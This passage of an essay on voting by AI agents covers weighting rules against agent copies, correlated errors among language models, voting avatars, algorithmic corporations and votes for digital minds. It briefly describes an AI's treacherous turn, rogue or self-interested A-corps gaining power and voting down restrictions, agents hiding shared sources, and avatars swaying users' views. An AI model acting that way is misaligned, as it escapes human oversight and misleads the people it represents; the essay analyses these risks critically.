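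Suppose B, C and D want a new rule that A and E oppose. With one vote per company, it passes 3 to 2. *One vote per controller* gives the same result if the companies know who controls every agent, because A's twenty agents then share one vote. But suppose B and C have agreed to support each other's proposals, as legislators regularly do, and the cluster's managers mistake that agreement for common control. They merge the two votes into one, the result becomes 2 to 2, and the new rule fails.

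The companies could avoid such all-or-nothing decisions by *discounting agents that vote alike*. One simple version measures the similarity of two agents as s = 2a − 1, where a is the share of past ballots on which they voted the same way. Negative values of s count as zero. Similarity is 1 for agents that always agree and about 0 for agents that vote at random. Each agent's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all agents, including itself.

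A's twenty agents always agree, so each has a weight of 1/20 and together they count as one vote. This version needs only the voting records, not proof of who controls which agents. But if companies B and C have agreed on 90% of past ballots because they run similar jobs, their similarity is 0.8. Each then has a weight of 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and together they have 1.11 votes instead of 2.

A can also exploit the formula. If A tells its agents to vote randomly on the half of the ballots it doesn't care about, any two of them will agree about 75% of the time. Their similarity drops to 0.5, and their total weight rises to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. If neither group resembles any other voter, A now has more weight than B and C combined, and the new rule fails. The discount still removes most of A's advantage, since A would otherwise have 20 votes. But it penalises companies for agreeing, so a company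 that persuades another in debate reduces the weight of both.

*Clone-robust weighting* bases weights on the distance between participants instead of their past votes. Each agent is a point in a space where distance measures how different two agents are, for example in their written positions or the data they use. Near-copies share roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. If A's twenty agents are identical and the other companies' agents are far apart, each company gets a fifth of the total weight, and each of A's agents gets a hundredth.

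The result depends almost entirely on how distance is measured. If the only information is a yes or no vote, all the yes votes count as copies of one another, and so do all the no votes. Each side then gets half the weight however many votes it has, which is the same tie as under Conitzer's rule. To avoid this, the companies need a measure that separates A's copies from independent companies with the same opinion, and an agent's writing may not provide one. If B's and C's agents take identical positions, B and C together get a quarter of the weight instead of two-fifths, and A's share rises from a fifth to a quarter even though A has done nothing.

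Limiting the total weight of near-copies also creates mathematical problems. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which developed the idea for combining AI benchmarks that partly duplicate one another, examines the strong requirement that a group's total weight should hardly change when another near-copy is added. This can give two points very different weights even when they are almost in the same place. Two honest companies with nearly the same position could then have votes with very different weights because one of them has a few more near-copies around it. The paper therefore considers weaker requirements, including one that allows the weights of points close to a newly added copy to change sharply.

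*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) studies weights based on graphs in which lines connect participants that are close together. It proves that for every clone-robust weighting of the kind it defines, there are graphs in which adding a participant raises the weight of one already there. An operator might therefore gain twice from an extra agent, from its own weight and from the weight it adds to another of the operator's agents. The theorem does not show how common such graphs are or how easily an operator could create one.

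Giving similar agents less weight therefore makes sense for pooling evidence, because agents that share sources each add less information. One vote per controller works better for representing interests or limiting power, because B and C are still two companies however often they agree.

### A limit on AI voting weight

Where people and AI agents vote together, a DAO could also limit the agents' combined weight. Xia and colleagues define this limit formally. If w(i) is the voting weight of participant i, and L is the largest share that AI agents may have, then

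(sum of w(i) over AI agents) ≤ L × (sum of w(i) over all participants).

The aim is for the results to reflect what human stakeholders want. Suppose 1,000 people vote by hand alongside 5,000 agents, and L limits the agents to 20% of the total vote. If each person has one vote, the agents can have 250 votes between them, or 0.05 each. Without the limit, they would have five-sixths of the total.

The formula works only if the DAO can tell AI voters from human ones, which requires the Sybil-resistant identities that current standards lack. Xia and colleagues add that no current DAO enforces such a limit. If A can register an agent as a person, that agent gets a full vote instead of a twentieth of one, so the limit increases the incentive to lie about which voters are agents. The votes themselves may not show which voters are AI. In one study they describe, AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals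 from eight DAOs, and their choices closely matched the actual outcomes.

Even if the DAO classifies every voter correctly, the limit doesn't stop one operator from dominating the agents' share. If A runs 4,000 of the 5,000 agents, it controls 200 of the agents' 250 votes. If A starts another 45,000, everyone else's agents together drop from 50 votes to 5. People who vote by hand keep their 80%, but others who vote through agents lose almost all their influence to A.

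The limit can't help the five companies, because every voter in their cluster is an AI agent. The agents always have 100% of the weight, so no L below 100% is possible unless people also vote. In a mixed electorate, the DAO could combine the limit with one vote per controller. But if it knew who controlled every agent, it could give each person one vote, cast by hand or through an agent, and would no longer need the limit for that purpose.

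## When separate agents do not judge independently

The question of whether the new scheduling software will crash under a heavy load has a right answer, whatever the companies would like it to be. Suppose A's twenty agents vote yes, the agents of B, C, D and E vote no, and each agent is right about such questions 70% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a majority. If voters judge independently, each is right with probability p, and the majority leads by d votes, then the majority is right with probability

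1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

Only the size of the lead matters, so a majority of eight votes to six is as likely to be right as one of two votes to none (84.5% in both cases). A's agents lead by 16 votes, so the chance that they are wrong is less than one in 700,000.

But if A's agents are copies that all repeat one judgement, there is really one yes against four noes, and the chance that the software will crash is about 7%. If the other four agents also took their answer from a single report by the software's vendor, there is one yes against one no, and the chance of a crash is 50%, even though the 24 ballots look the same in all three cases.

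### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct, and every voter picks one. All voters are equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and they vote independently. The probability that the majority of an odd number n of voters is right is then

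P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. This probability rises with n and approaches certainty. With p = 0.7, it is 70% for one voter, 84% for five, 90% for nine and 98% for 25. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse. With p = 0.4, a majority of 25 voters is right only 15% of the time.

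Voters are independent if, once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong doesn't change the odds that another did. Independent voters can still agree most of the time, because good judges often reach the same correct answer. But if a misleading sentence in the software's manual fools one agent and is likely to fool the rest, their errors won't cancel out, and the theorem no longer applies.

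### The effective number of votes

A standard formula estimates how much information correlated votes lose. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of each score and ρ the average correlation between two voters' scores. The variance of the average of n scores is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The term nσ² comes from the individual votes, and the other term comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters. With m independent votes, the variance would be σ²/m. The *effective number of votes* is the m that makes the two variances equal:

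n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Every vote counts in full when ρ is 0, and any number of votes counts as one when ρ is 1. For values in between, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. With ρ = 0.391, nine votes count as about 2.2, and a thousand count as about 2.6.

The effective number measures how steady the average is, not how often the majority is right. Suppose each agent has an 85% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, but one question in ten contains a trap that cuts this to 30%. The majority in a very large group gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap question wrong, so its accuracy is about 90%. If the trap cut each agent's chance only to 60%, the majority in a large enough group would get almost all the trap questions right too, even though the agents' errors would still be correlated and the effective number would stay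 below about 26. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that adding voters can't remove the errors on questions where something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

### Nine models and about two votes

The value 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

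Kohli scored each model as right or wrong on each question and calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of models. The correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

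The majority was right 72.0% of the time, far below the 94% or so that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions:

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another collection | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
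| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number on the first task to 1.94.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 51 questions that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the models. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar ambiguity, the average correlation fell to 0.06. And the correlation was highest on the last task in the table, which has fixed correct answers.

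The ceiling of 2.6 applies to panels whose members are as strongly correlated as these nine, although Kohli describes it as a ceiling for any panel of current models. Other researchers have found both weaker and stronger correlations. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. Their average correlation was 0.36, so they counted as about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

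### The majority and its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the models make the same mistakes.

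That conclusion is too strong. The majority vote scored almost ten percentage points above the models' average of about 75%, and it beat 11 of the 15. A company that didn't know which model was best would have gained by asking all of them. Correlation is also only part of the reason the majority lost to Gemini, since the vote of a model that scored 57.7% counted as much as Gemini's.

Manrique and colleagues also point out that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which they take as a sign that the models collectively knew the answers. But if 15 models had each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

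If the companies can test models in advance, they can choose ones with different weaknesses for the panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that when errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a more varied panel of less accurate models can do better. In one of the paper's examples, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answers a medical question correctly, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because its GPT models make the same mistake.

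### Why models from different developers err together

Renting from different developers may not give the companies independent judgements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, it happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

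On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. On the smaller one, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Companies that each choose one of the best models may therefore get similar mistakes even from different suppliers.

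Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of this overlap is desirable, since every firm should reject an unsuitable applicant, but the other firms may also overlook a qualified applicant whom one model underrates.

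Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The results below are for the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
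| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models count as fewer than one and a half votes, yet their majority is the most accurate. A few good judges who make the same mistakes can still be better than many poor judges who make different ones. (The first row's majority score is low partly because ties, which occurred on 13% of the pairs, count as errors.)

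Leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated with one another (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest number of effective votes.

Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Mistakes in the answer key could be part of it, because accurate models all appear wrong when the key is wrong. If 4% of the reference answers were mistaken and each model made unrelated errors on another 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. The companies should check a sample of shared errors by hand before they conclude that the models have the same blind spot.

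### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model are far less independent than different models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They estimated *latent* correlations, meaning correlations between the underlying scores assumed to produce each yes or no vote. These are usually higher than correlations between the votes themselves, so they are the wrong input for the formula for effective votes.

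When one model answered the same question several times, the median latent correlation between its answers was 1.00, and taking a majority of three answers instead of one barely improved the results. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest mathematical model, if an unlimited number of agents had that correlation and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes can beat this limit.

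Correlation is especially dangerous when the companies require unanimous approval as a safeguard. Suppose each of five agents fails to notice a serious fault 25% of the time. All five would miss it in about one case in a thousand if they judged independently, but in one case in four if they were perfect copies.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain why adding copies of a model improves a vote so little. As more copies vote, the winning answer becomes more likely to be the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. They tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On one set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time, but voting achieved hardly any of that possible improvement.

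Averaging numerical estimates worked little better. When the copies estimated quantities such as distances and populations, about 87% of their squared error came from a bias that all the copies shared on a given question. Letting copies read one another's answers and revise their own improved their results in mathematics, but the improvement was almost the same with one other copy (26.5 percentage points) as with 29 (26.6). Fortuna and Bertalanič think that much of this gain came from the chance to reason before answering.

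In these experiments, all the copies received the same question and nothing else. Agents that run on one model but see different material can be more independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at council meetings in three ways, using the same model with different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

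### Thirty-two reports on one document

Shared documents and shared models are separate causes of correlated errors. Bara measured both in the experiment where 32 reports from one source made a range of estimates much too narrow. A small language model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to calculate the total. The memos were somewhat inaccurate, so even a reader who made no mistakes would have been slightly wrong about the true revenue.

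Each range should have had a 95% chance of containing the true value. When Bara treated the reports as independent, *coverage*, the proportion of ranges that did contain it, fell from 94.0% with one report to 26.3% with 32.

Reading a memo more times can correct a reader's mistakes, but not errors in the memo itself. The memo accounted for about a third of the variance in a report's error. If the model's reading mistakes had been uncorrelated from one reading to the next, 32 reports would have counted as about 2.8 votes under the formula for effective votes. But the model tended to repeat its mistakes on the same memo, giving them a correlation of 0.719, so the 32 reports counted as only about 1.2 votes.

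Correcting for the shared memo raised coverage to between 0.850 and 0.940, depending on the number of reports. Also correcting for the repeated slips raised it to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara tried the second correction only after seeing that the first fell short, but he estimated its values from separate data. The result is therefore still good evidence that knowing where a report came from isn't enough.

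Treating 16 reports from the same model as independent gave coverage of 0.927 when each report came from a different memo, but 0.400 when they all came from one memo. On this task, at least, the model provided far more evidence by reading 16 sources than by reading one source 16 times.

### Why the reports can't show their source

Bara also proves that nobody can always tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Suppose two reports both say that the software will crash, each source is right 70% of the time, and the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of a crash is 0.700. If it is independent, the probability is

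0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

Someone who sees only the two reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so they will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. Similar wording can suggest a shared source but can't prove one, since two engineers who run separate tests may both write "it crashed under load".

Bara also tested a common defence, *deduplication*, which groups reports with similar text and counts each group once. Each set of four reports came from either one memo or four, and a program supplied explanations in either similar or varied wording. Varying the wording increased the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

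This test was deliberately harsh. The program wrote the explanations without seeing the estimates or the original reasoning, so the text contained almost no information about the source. The result shows that rewording can defeat this kind of deduplication, but the test doesn't measure how often deduplication would fail on ordinary reports. The study is a preprint by a single author who tested one small model on one kind of synthetic document, so its exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, though the proof about the two reports doesn't depend on the experiments.

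The companies therefore need to ask which logs, documents and earlier reports each agent used. Honest answers would reveal obvious overlap, but two apparently separate test logs could still share a fault in the test program. The model's training is also a shared source. Bara invented the companies in his memos so that the model couldn't already know anything about them, but real agents may all have learned the same false claim about the software before they read any logs.

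Agents also have a reason to hide shared sources if independent reports carry more weight. Bara suggests that participants could use cryptography to prove that their sources don't overlap without revealing them. He leaves open how to make participants report their sources truthfully.

### Five interests and one judgement

The number of interests behind a group of agents and the number of independent judgements they provide can differ in either direction:

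| Agents | Interests | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Five rival companies' agents, on one model, reading one vendor report | 5 | Little more than 1 |
| Five rival companies' agents, on different models, each with its own tests | 5 | Up to 5 |
| A's twenty agents, on one model, reading one test log | 1 | Little more than 1 |
| A's twenty agents, on one model, each testing a different machine | 1 | Several, perhaps many |

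Five rival companies that rent the same model still have separate interests. But if their five agents all read the same vendor report and say that the software is safe, the companies should be only slightly more confident than if one agent had said so. Five such reports would count as about 1.2 independent reports, given the correlation that Bara's estimates imply for readers of the same memo.

Even if each of A's agents has tested a different machine, the companies should treat the results with care, because A could run forty tests and report only the twenty that suit it. They could ask A to list its tests in advance and publish every log, so that B's engineer can repeat some of the tests. The number of effective votes measures how far errors overlap, so it doesn't show whether a participant has misreported its findings.

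Clone-robust rules and discounts for similar votes can't show why agents agree. The agents may have copied one another, made the same mistake or all been right. To tell these cases apart, the companies need questions with known answers. They could give all 24 agents a few hundred old scheduling problems, record which ones each agent gets wrong, and calculate ρ from the errors. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 to 300 questions.

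### Human voters

One objection is that people don't judge independently either. They read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and follow the same opinion leaders, whom *Bridging Dependence* treats as a source of correlation in its model of voting. Bara notes that Dietrich and List (2004) showed the jury theorem can fail when all jurors rely on the same evidence, however competent they are. He also cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people counted information from a common source twice.

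Kohli compared the models with people on the three question sets that people had labelled. Ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set, while the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. By the same formula, the ceiling would be about 6 to 12 for people and about 3 or less for the models.

This comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are. The test treated the answer most of the hundred people chose as correct, so if most of them shared a misunderstanding, it marked them right and the models wrong. Kohli also drew each group of ten from the pooled answers as if the people were interchangeable, which hides any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes. The results suggest that people are more independent than these models on such questions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

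The objection is right that we should not ignore agents' evidence because they are imperfectly independent while accepting people's. If five human engineers have all read the same vendor report and tested nothing themselves, we should discount their agreement in a similar way. People also keep their votes in an election when their judgments are correlated, because those votes also represent their interests and limit the power of others.

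But new human voters usually bring some experience of their own, while a thousand copies of an agent can all miss the same problem. The copies' unanimous vote may look more convincing than a split vote among five engineers. If each engineer has tested the software on a different machine, the companies will learn more by finding out why the engineers disagree than by counting the copies' votes.

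## Who or what should hold the vote

The five companies' agents cast votes that belong to the companies. If A's agent crashes on the day of the ballot, A can send another one or vote by hand, and the crashed agent loses nothing. The law could instead create a new kind of company that AI agents run, and let that company vote. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, they might deserve votes themselves. The choice of who holds the vote matters for representing interests and limiting power, but an agent can contribute evidence without a vote.

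### People hold the votes and agents cast them

Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposes giving every citizen a "voting avatar", an agent that debates and votes on their behalf. He starts from direct democracy, in which citizens decide questions themselves instead of electing representatives. The questions facing a large society are too many and too complicated for everyone to study. When Madrid let its citizens vote online on plans to renovate one of its main squares, only 8% of those eligible took part. Not voting can be sensible, because one vote hardly ever changes the result and forming an opinion takes time. An agent that knew a person's views could do the reading and voting with almost no effort from that person, so everyone could take part in every decision.

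Grandi illustrates the idea with a story about a citizen named Sylvia. A central authority authenticates her avatar, and only she may give it instructions. Each morning she receives a list of the day's votes, which she usually ignores. The avatar reads opinions online, consults influential avatars and works out how to vote. It has learned her views from her emails, her conversations on social media and the votes she casts herself every month. She corrects it when it goes wrong. When it once suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, based on dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity, she spent five minutes explaining her actual views on immigration.

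Under this scheme the number of votes depends on the number of citizens, so nobody gains by copying an avatar. Sylvia's avatar could run as a thousand instances and still cast one vote. High turnout would also make fake voters easier to handle. Meir and colleagues' method, which adds virtual votes for the status quo, can give both of its guarantees only if more than half of the honest voters take part.

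The main objection is that on most days the avatar only predicts what Sylvia would decide, and it may be wrong. Grandi accepts that representing a voter's views is an unsolved problem, and that avatars will have to explain their votes convincingly. But without avatars, people often have no influence at all, like 92% of Madrid's eligible voters. Sylvia can read her avatar's reasons and overrule it before the vote, which she can't do with a member of parliament. Some of the 92% may have wanted to leave the decision to people who use the square, so an avatar should also be able to abstain.

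Avatars would also generate detailed data about how people vote, which would help anyone who wants to buy votes. Grandi hopes that cryptography can prevent this. He does not settle the legal status of votes cast by agents. As a first step, he suggests tools that only help people form an opinion, building on websites such as Vote Match in Britain and Stemwijzer in the Netherlands.

DAOs could adopt voting agents sooner than governments because their members already vote through software. Xia and colleagues list "governance voting" among the abilities that an agent on a blockchain might declare, and they cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a total market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. But they describe the research on agents in governance as isolated studies. In the test on 3,383 past proposals, the agents' votes closely matched the actual outcomes, but this doesn't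 show that an agent can represent a particular member. An agent that always sided with the majority would match every outcome and still misrepresent the members who were in the minority.

A DAO member who wants certainty could use a simple program, such as one that votes against any proposal to spend more than $50,000. Xia and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify a rule-based program, but not yet a language model with 13 billion parameters. A language model can consider what the money is for, but nobody can prove in advance that it will vote as the member wants.

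### When one model casts most of the votes

Suppose a million people vote on a proposal, and 520,000 of them would support it if they studied it. Avatars from one provider vote on behalf of 80% of the people on each side, and everyone else votes directly. If the avatars misjudge 5% of their users at random, they vote no for 20,800 supporters and yes for 19,200 opponents. These mistakes nearly cancel out, and the proposal passes with 518,400 votes.

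Suppose the model tends to vote no when it is unsure. It misjudges 5% of the supporters, as before, but none of the opponents. The proposal gets 499,200 votes and fails, although the avatars make only about half as many mistakes. Few people would notice, because the avatars vote correctly for 97% of their users.

In general, let v be the share of voters who support a proposal, where v is more than one half, and let s be the share on each side who use the provider. The proposal fails if the avatars wrongly vote no for more than

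(v − 1/2) / (sv)

of the supporters who use them. This is 4.8% in the example. If only 20% of voters used the provider, it would be about 19%, so the danger depends heavily on how many people use the same model.

Using models from several providers would make it harder for any one provider to control most of the votes by secretly changing its model. It would help less with unintended errors, because models from different developers often make the same ones.

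A better way to find one-sided mistakes is to ask a random sample of users to vote by hand before they see what their avatars propose. In a sample of 2,000, the random errors above would produce about 52 wrong no votes and 48 wrong yes votes. The model that votes no when unsure would also produce about 52 wrong no votes but no wrong yes votes, an imbalance that is easy to spot.

This test can't detect an avatar that changes its user's mind. Sylvia finds her conversation with her avatar about immigration very helpful for forming a solid view, so the avatar influences the opinions it is supposed to represent. If a provider's model pushed millions of users in the same direction, their own votes would agree with their avatars', and the provider would pass the test. Sylvia's avatar links its reasons to writers she trusts and to her own past decisions, which makes such pressure easier to notice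 but doesn't prevent it. Important votes should therefore require users to confirm their avatar's choice, preferably after reading arguments the avatar didn't select.

### The algorithmic corporation

To make agents answerable to the law, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is in the public record.

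Every act of an A-corp must carry its digital certificate. One agent starts with a private key that gives it full powers, including spending the A-corp's money and settling its lawsuits. It can then issue limited tokens to other agents. In the story of the slow internet connection, one copy of Claude might get permission to inspect the network's settings, another to look for outside services but not buy them, and another to spend up to $100.

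A bank or supplier would check the token against a public registry, which holds the A-corp's public keys and can list what each agent may do. An entry might allow an agent to commit the A-corp to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date.

An A-corp is also responsible for everything an agent does with the certificate, and only for that. It can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority. When an employee of an ordinary company causes harm, by contrast, a court may have to decide whether the act was part of the job. An A-corp's owners normally risk only what they have invested, but courts could make them pay more if, for example, they used the A-corp to hide a fraud or gave it too little money.

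Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public. Customers may insist on a certificate, but a pedestrian cannot check for one before being hit by an AI-driven car, and a money launderer would prefer an agent without one.

The proposal is less clear about who can look up the owner. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans, but also that a trading partner needn't learn the owner's identity unless an investigation requires it. They compare this to a shop that accepts a card while the bank keeps the customer's details. That would be enough for trade, but anyone who counts votes must at least be able to find out which A-corps have the same owner.

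### Would an A-corp's agents share its goals?

Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would sort agents into units with coherent goals without anyone having to measure those goals. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents need resources, above all computing power, to achieve their goals.
2. The A-corp owns the resources, and agents can use them only with its permission.
3. An agent with full powers can spend everything on its own goals, and the agent that let it in has no legal remedy.
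4. The agent in charge will therefore give full powers only to agents that it is confident share its goals, and narrow permissions to the rest.
5. A-corps that get this wrong will squander their resources and fail, so the survivors will be those that act coherently.

A copy of Claude could safely share its powers with exact copies of itself, unless its goals were indexical (defined relative to whichever copy holds them). In that case, each copy would try to use the resources for its own success.

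Sharing can still be wise despite the risk of loss. Suppose the agent in charge has resources worth 100 to its goals. If it gives another agent full powers, the resources become worth 150 when their goals match and nothing when they conflict. With a 30% chance of conflict, sharing is worth 0.7 × 150 = 105 on average, more than the original 100, so the agent should share. If a hundred A-corps took this gamble, about thirty would end up under agents with conflicting goals. Agents should accept a larger risk when they have more to gain by working together.

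The argument then depends on those thirty A-corps failing, which takes time. This may work for businesses that trade for years, but an A-corp founded for a single ballot can vote and close before it runs out of money. Survival also doesn't prove that an A-corp's agents share goals. Many human companies last for decades with quarrelling boards, and Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to employ agents with different goals and reward them by letting them use some of the resources.

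An agent that cares only about its present task also has little reason to protect the A-corp's future. If its goal is to win a vote, it loses nothing by spending all of the A-corp's money on winning.

These gaps matter less for liability, which is what Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp for. If an A-corp has to pay damages, all of its agents have less to spend, so even agents that disagree about much else have a reason to prevent harm. An A-corp rarely loses money by casting a bad vote, so its agents don't have the same shared reason to vote well.

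Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disagrees with the agents might withdraw all the assets and close the A-corp. Agents that need those assets therefore have good reason to vote as the owner wants, even if the owner never instructs them to.

### Fear, betrayal and oligarchy

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that reliably works towards a result will tend to avoid losing what it needs to achieve it, so penalties can deter it whether or not it feels anything. This is a good reply to the possible objection that penalties deter people partly because people feel fear and pain, and it means that experiments can test the claim.

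Another worry is what AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals. An A-corp could help it gain that power by giving it money and legal rights. Arbel and colleagues answer that a harmful system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. Agents that can make money legally also have less reason to break the law. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would want to stop a rogue A-corp, and could do so with the tools they had developed to monitor their own agents.

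These are reasons to expect fewer betrayals, but they apply only while the courts can enforce their orders. The threat of losing its legal rights would not deter a system that waits until it no longer needs the legal order. The other A-corps may not help either if most run on the same model and have the same hidden goals.

The objection most relevant to voting is that successful A-corps could gradually take over the economy and leave human beings with little power. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, for example through a basic income. For threats other than inequality, they answer that humans "will retain the power to vote". People could ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they have earned trust, or require developers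 to train their models in different ways so that A-corps don't all have the same goals.

This reply fails if A-corps can vote in public elections, because they could then vote against the taxes and restrictions meant to keep them in check. Anyone who accepts the argument for A-corps as a way to assign liability therefore has a strong reason not to give them public votes.

### Counting A-corps by owner

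A club or a computing cluster might still consider giving each A-corp a vote, as it does with ordinary companies, but the proposal sets no limit on how many A-corps one person can own. Arbel and colleagues doubt that anyone would set up a new A-corp for every instance, because each must be registered and funded, and dividing the instances this way would get in the way of their work. They note that the telephone company AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

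AT&T would gain little from creating extra corporations, but extra A-corps would be valuable if each came with a vote. If a new A-corp costs $500, Company A could win any simple majority vote among the five companies by spending $2,000 to found four more. That would be a bargain if the vote were about spare machine time worth $90,000 to A.

The cluster would have to group A-corps by owner, so that A's twenty A-corps shared one vote. The registry would make this much easier, though the cluster would still have to deal with joint owners and employees who own an A-corp on paper for their employer. The owners would then hold the votes, and an A-corp would just be another way to cast them, with a better record of who authorised what.

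### Votes for digital minds

An agent with interests of its own would have a stronger claim to a vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses machines that are conscious, have desires, and can reason and make their own decisions. Such *digital minds* could have *moral status*, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake.

Four claims about these minds may each seem reasonable:

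- Some digital minds could have interests that count as much as a person's.
- Everyone whose interests count that much should have an equal vote.
- How a mind came into existence doesn't affect its moral status, so an exact copy has the same status as the original.
- Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind quickly and cheaply.

If all four are true, whoever makes the most copies can win every election. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Human minds could pose the same problem. The forum post *Ideas wanted* asks what would happen to democracy if they could run as software, and one person could be "copied, again and again".

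A simple solution is to reserve votes for human beings. Shulman and Bostrom consider the argument that a community may favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But this argument wouldn't exclude digital minds that had become part of the community, perhaps as administrators or personal assistants. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other people. If two minds worked the same way and had the same experiences, the fact that one ran on a chip would be a poor reason to ignore its interests.

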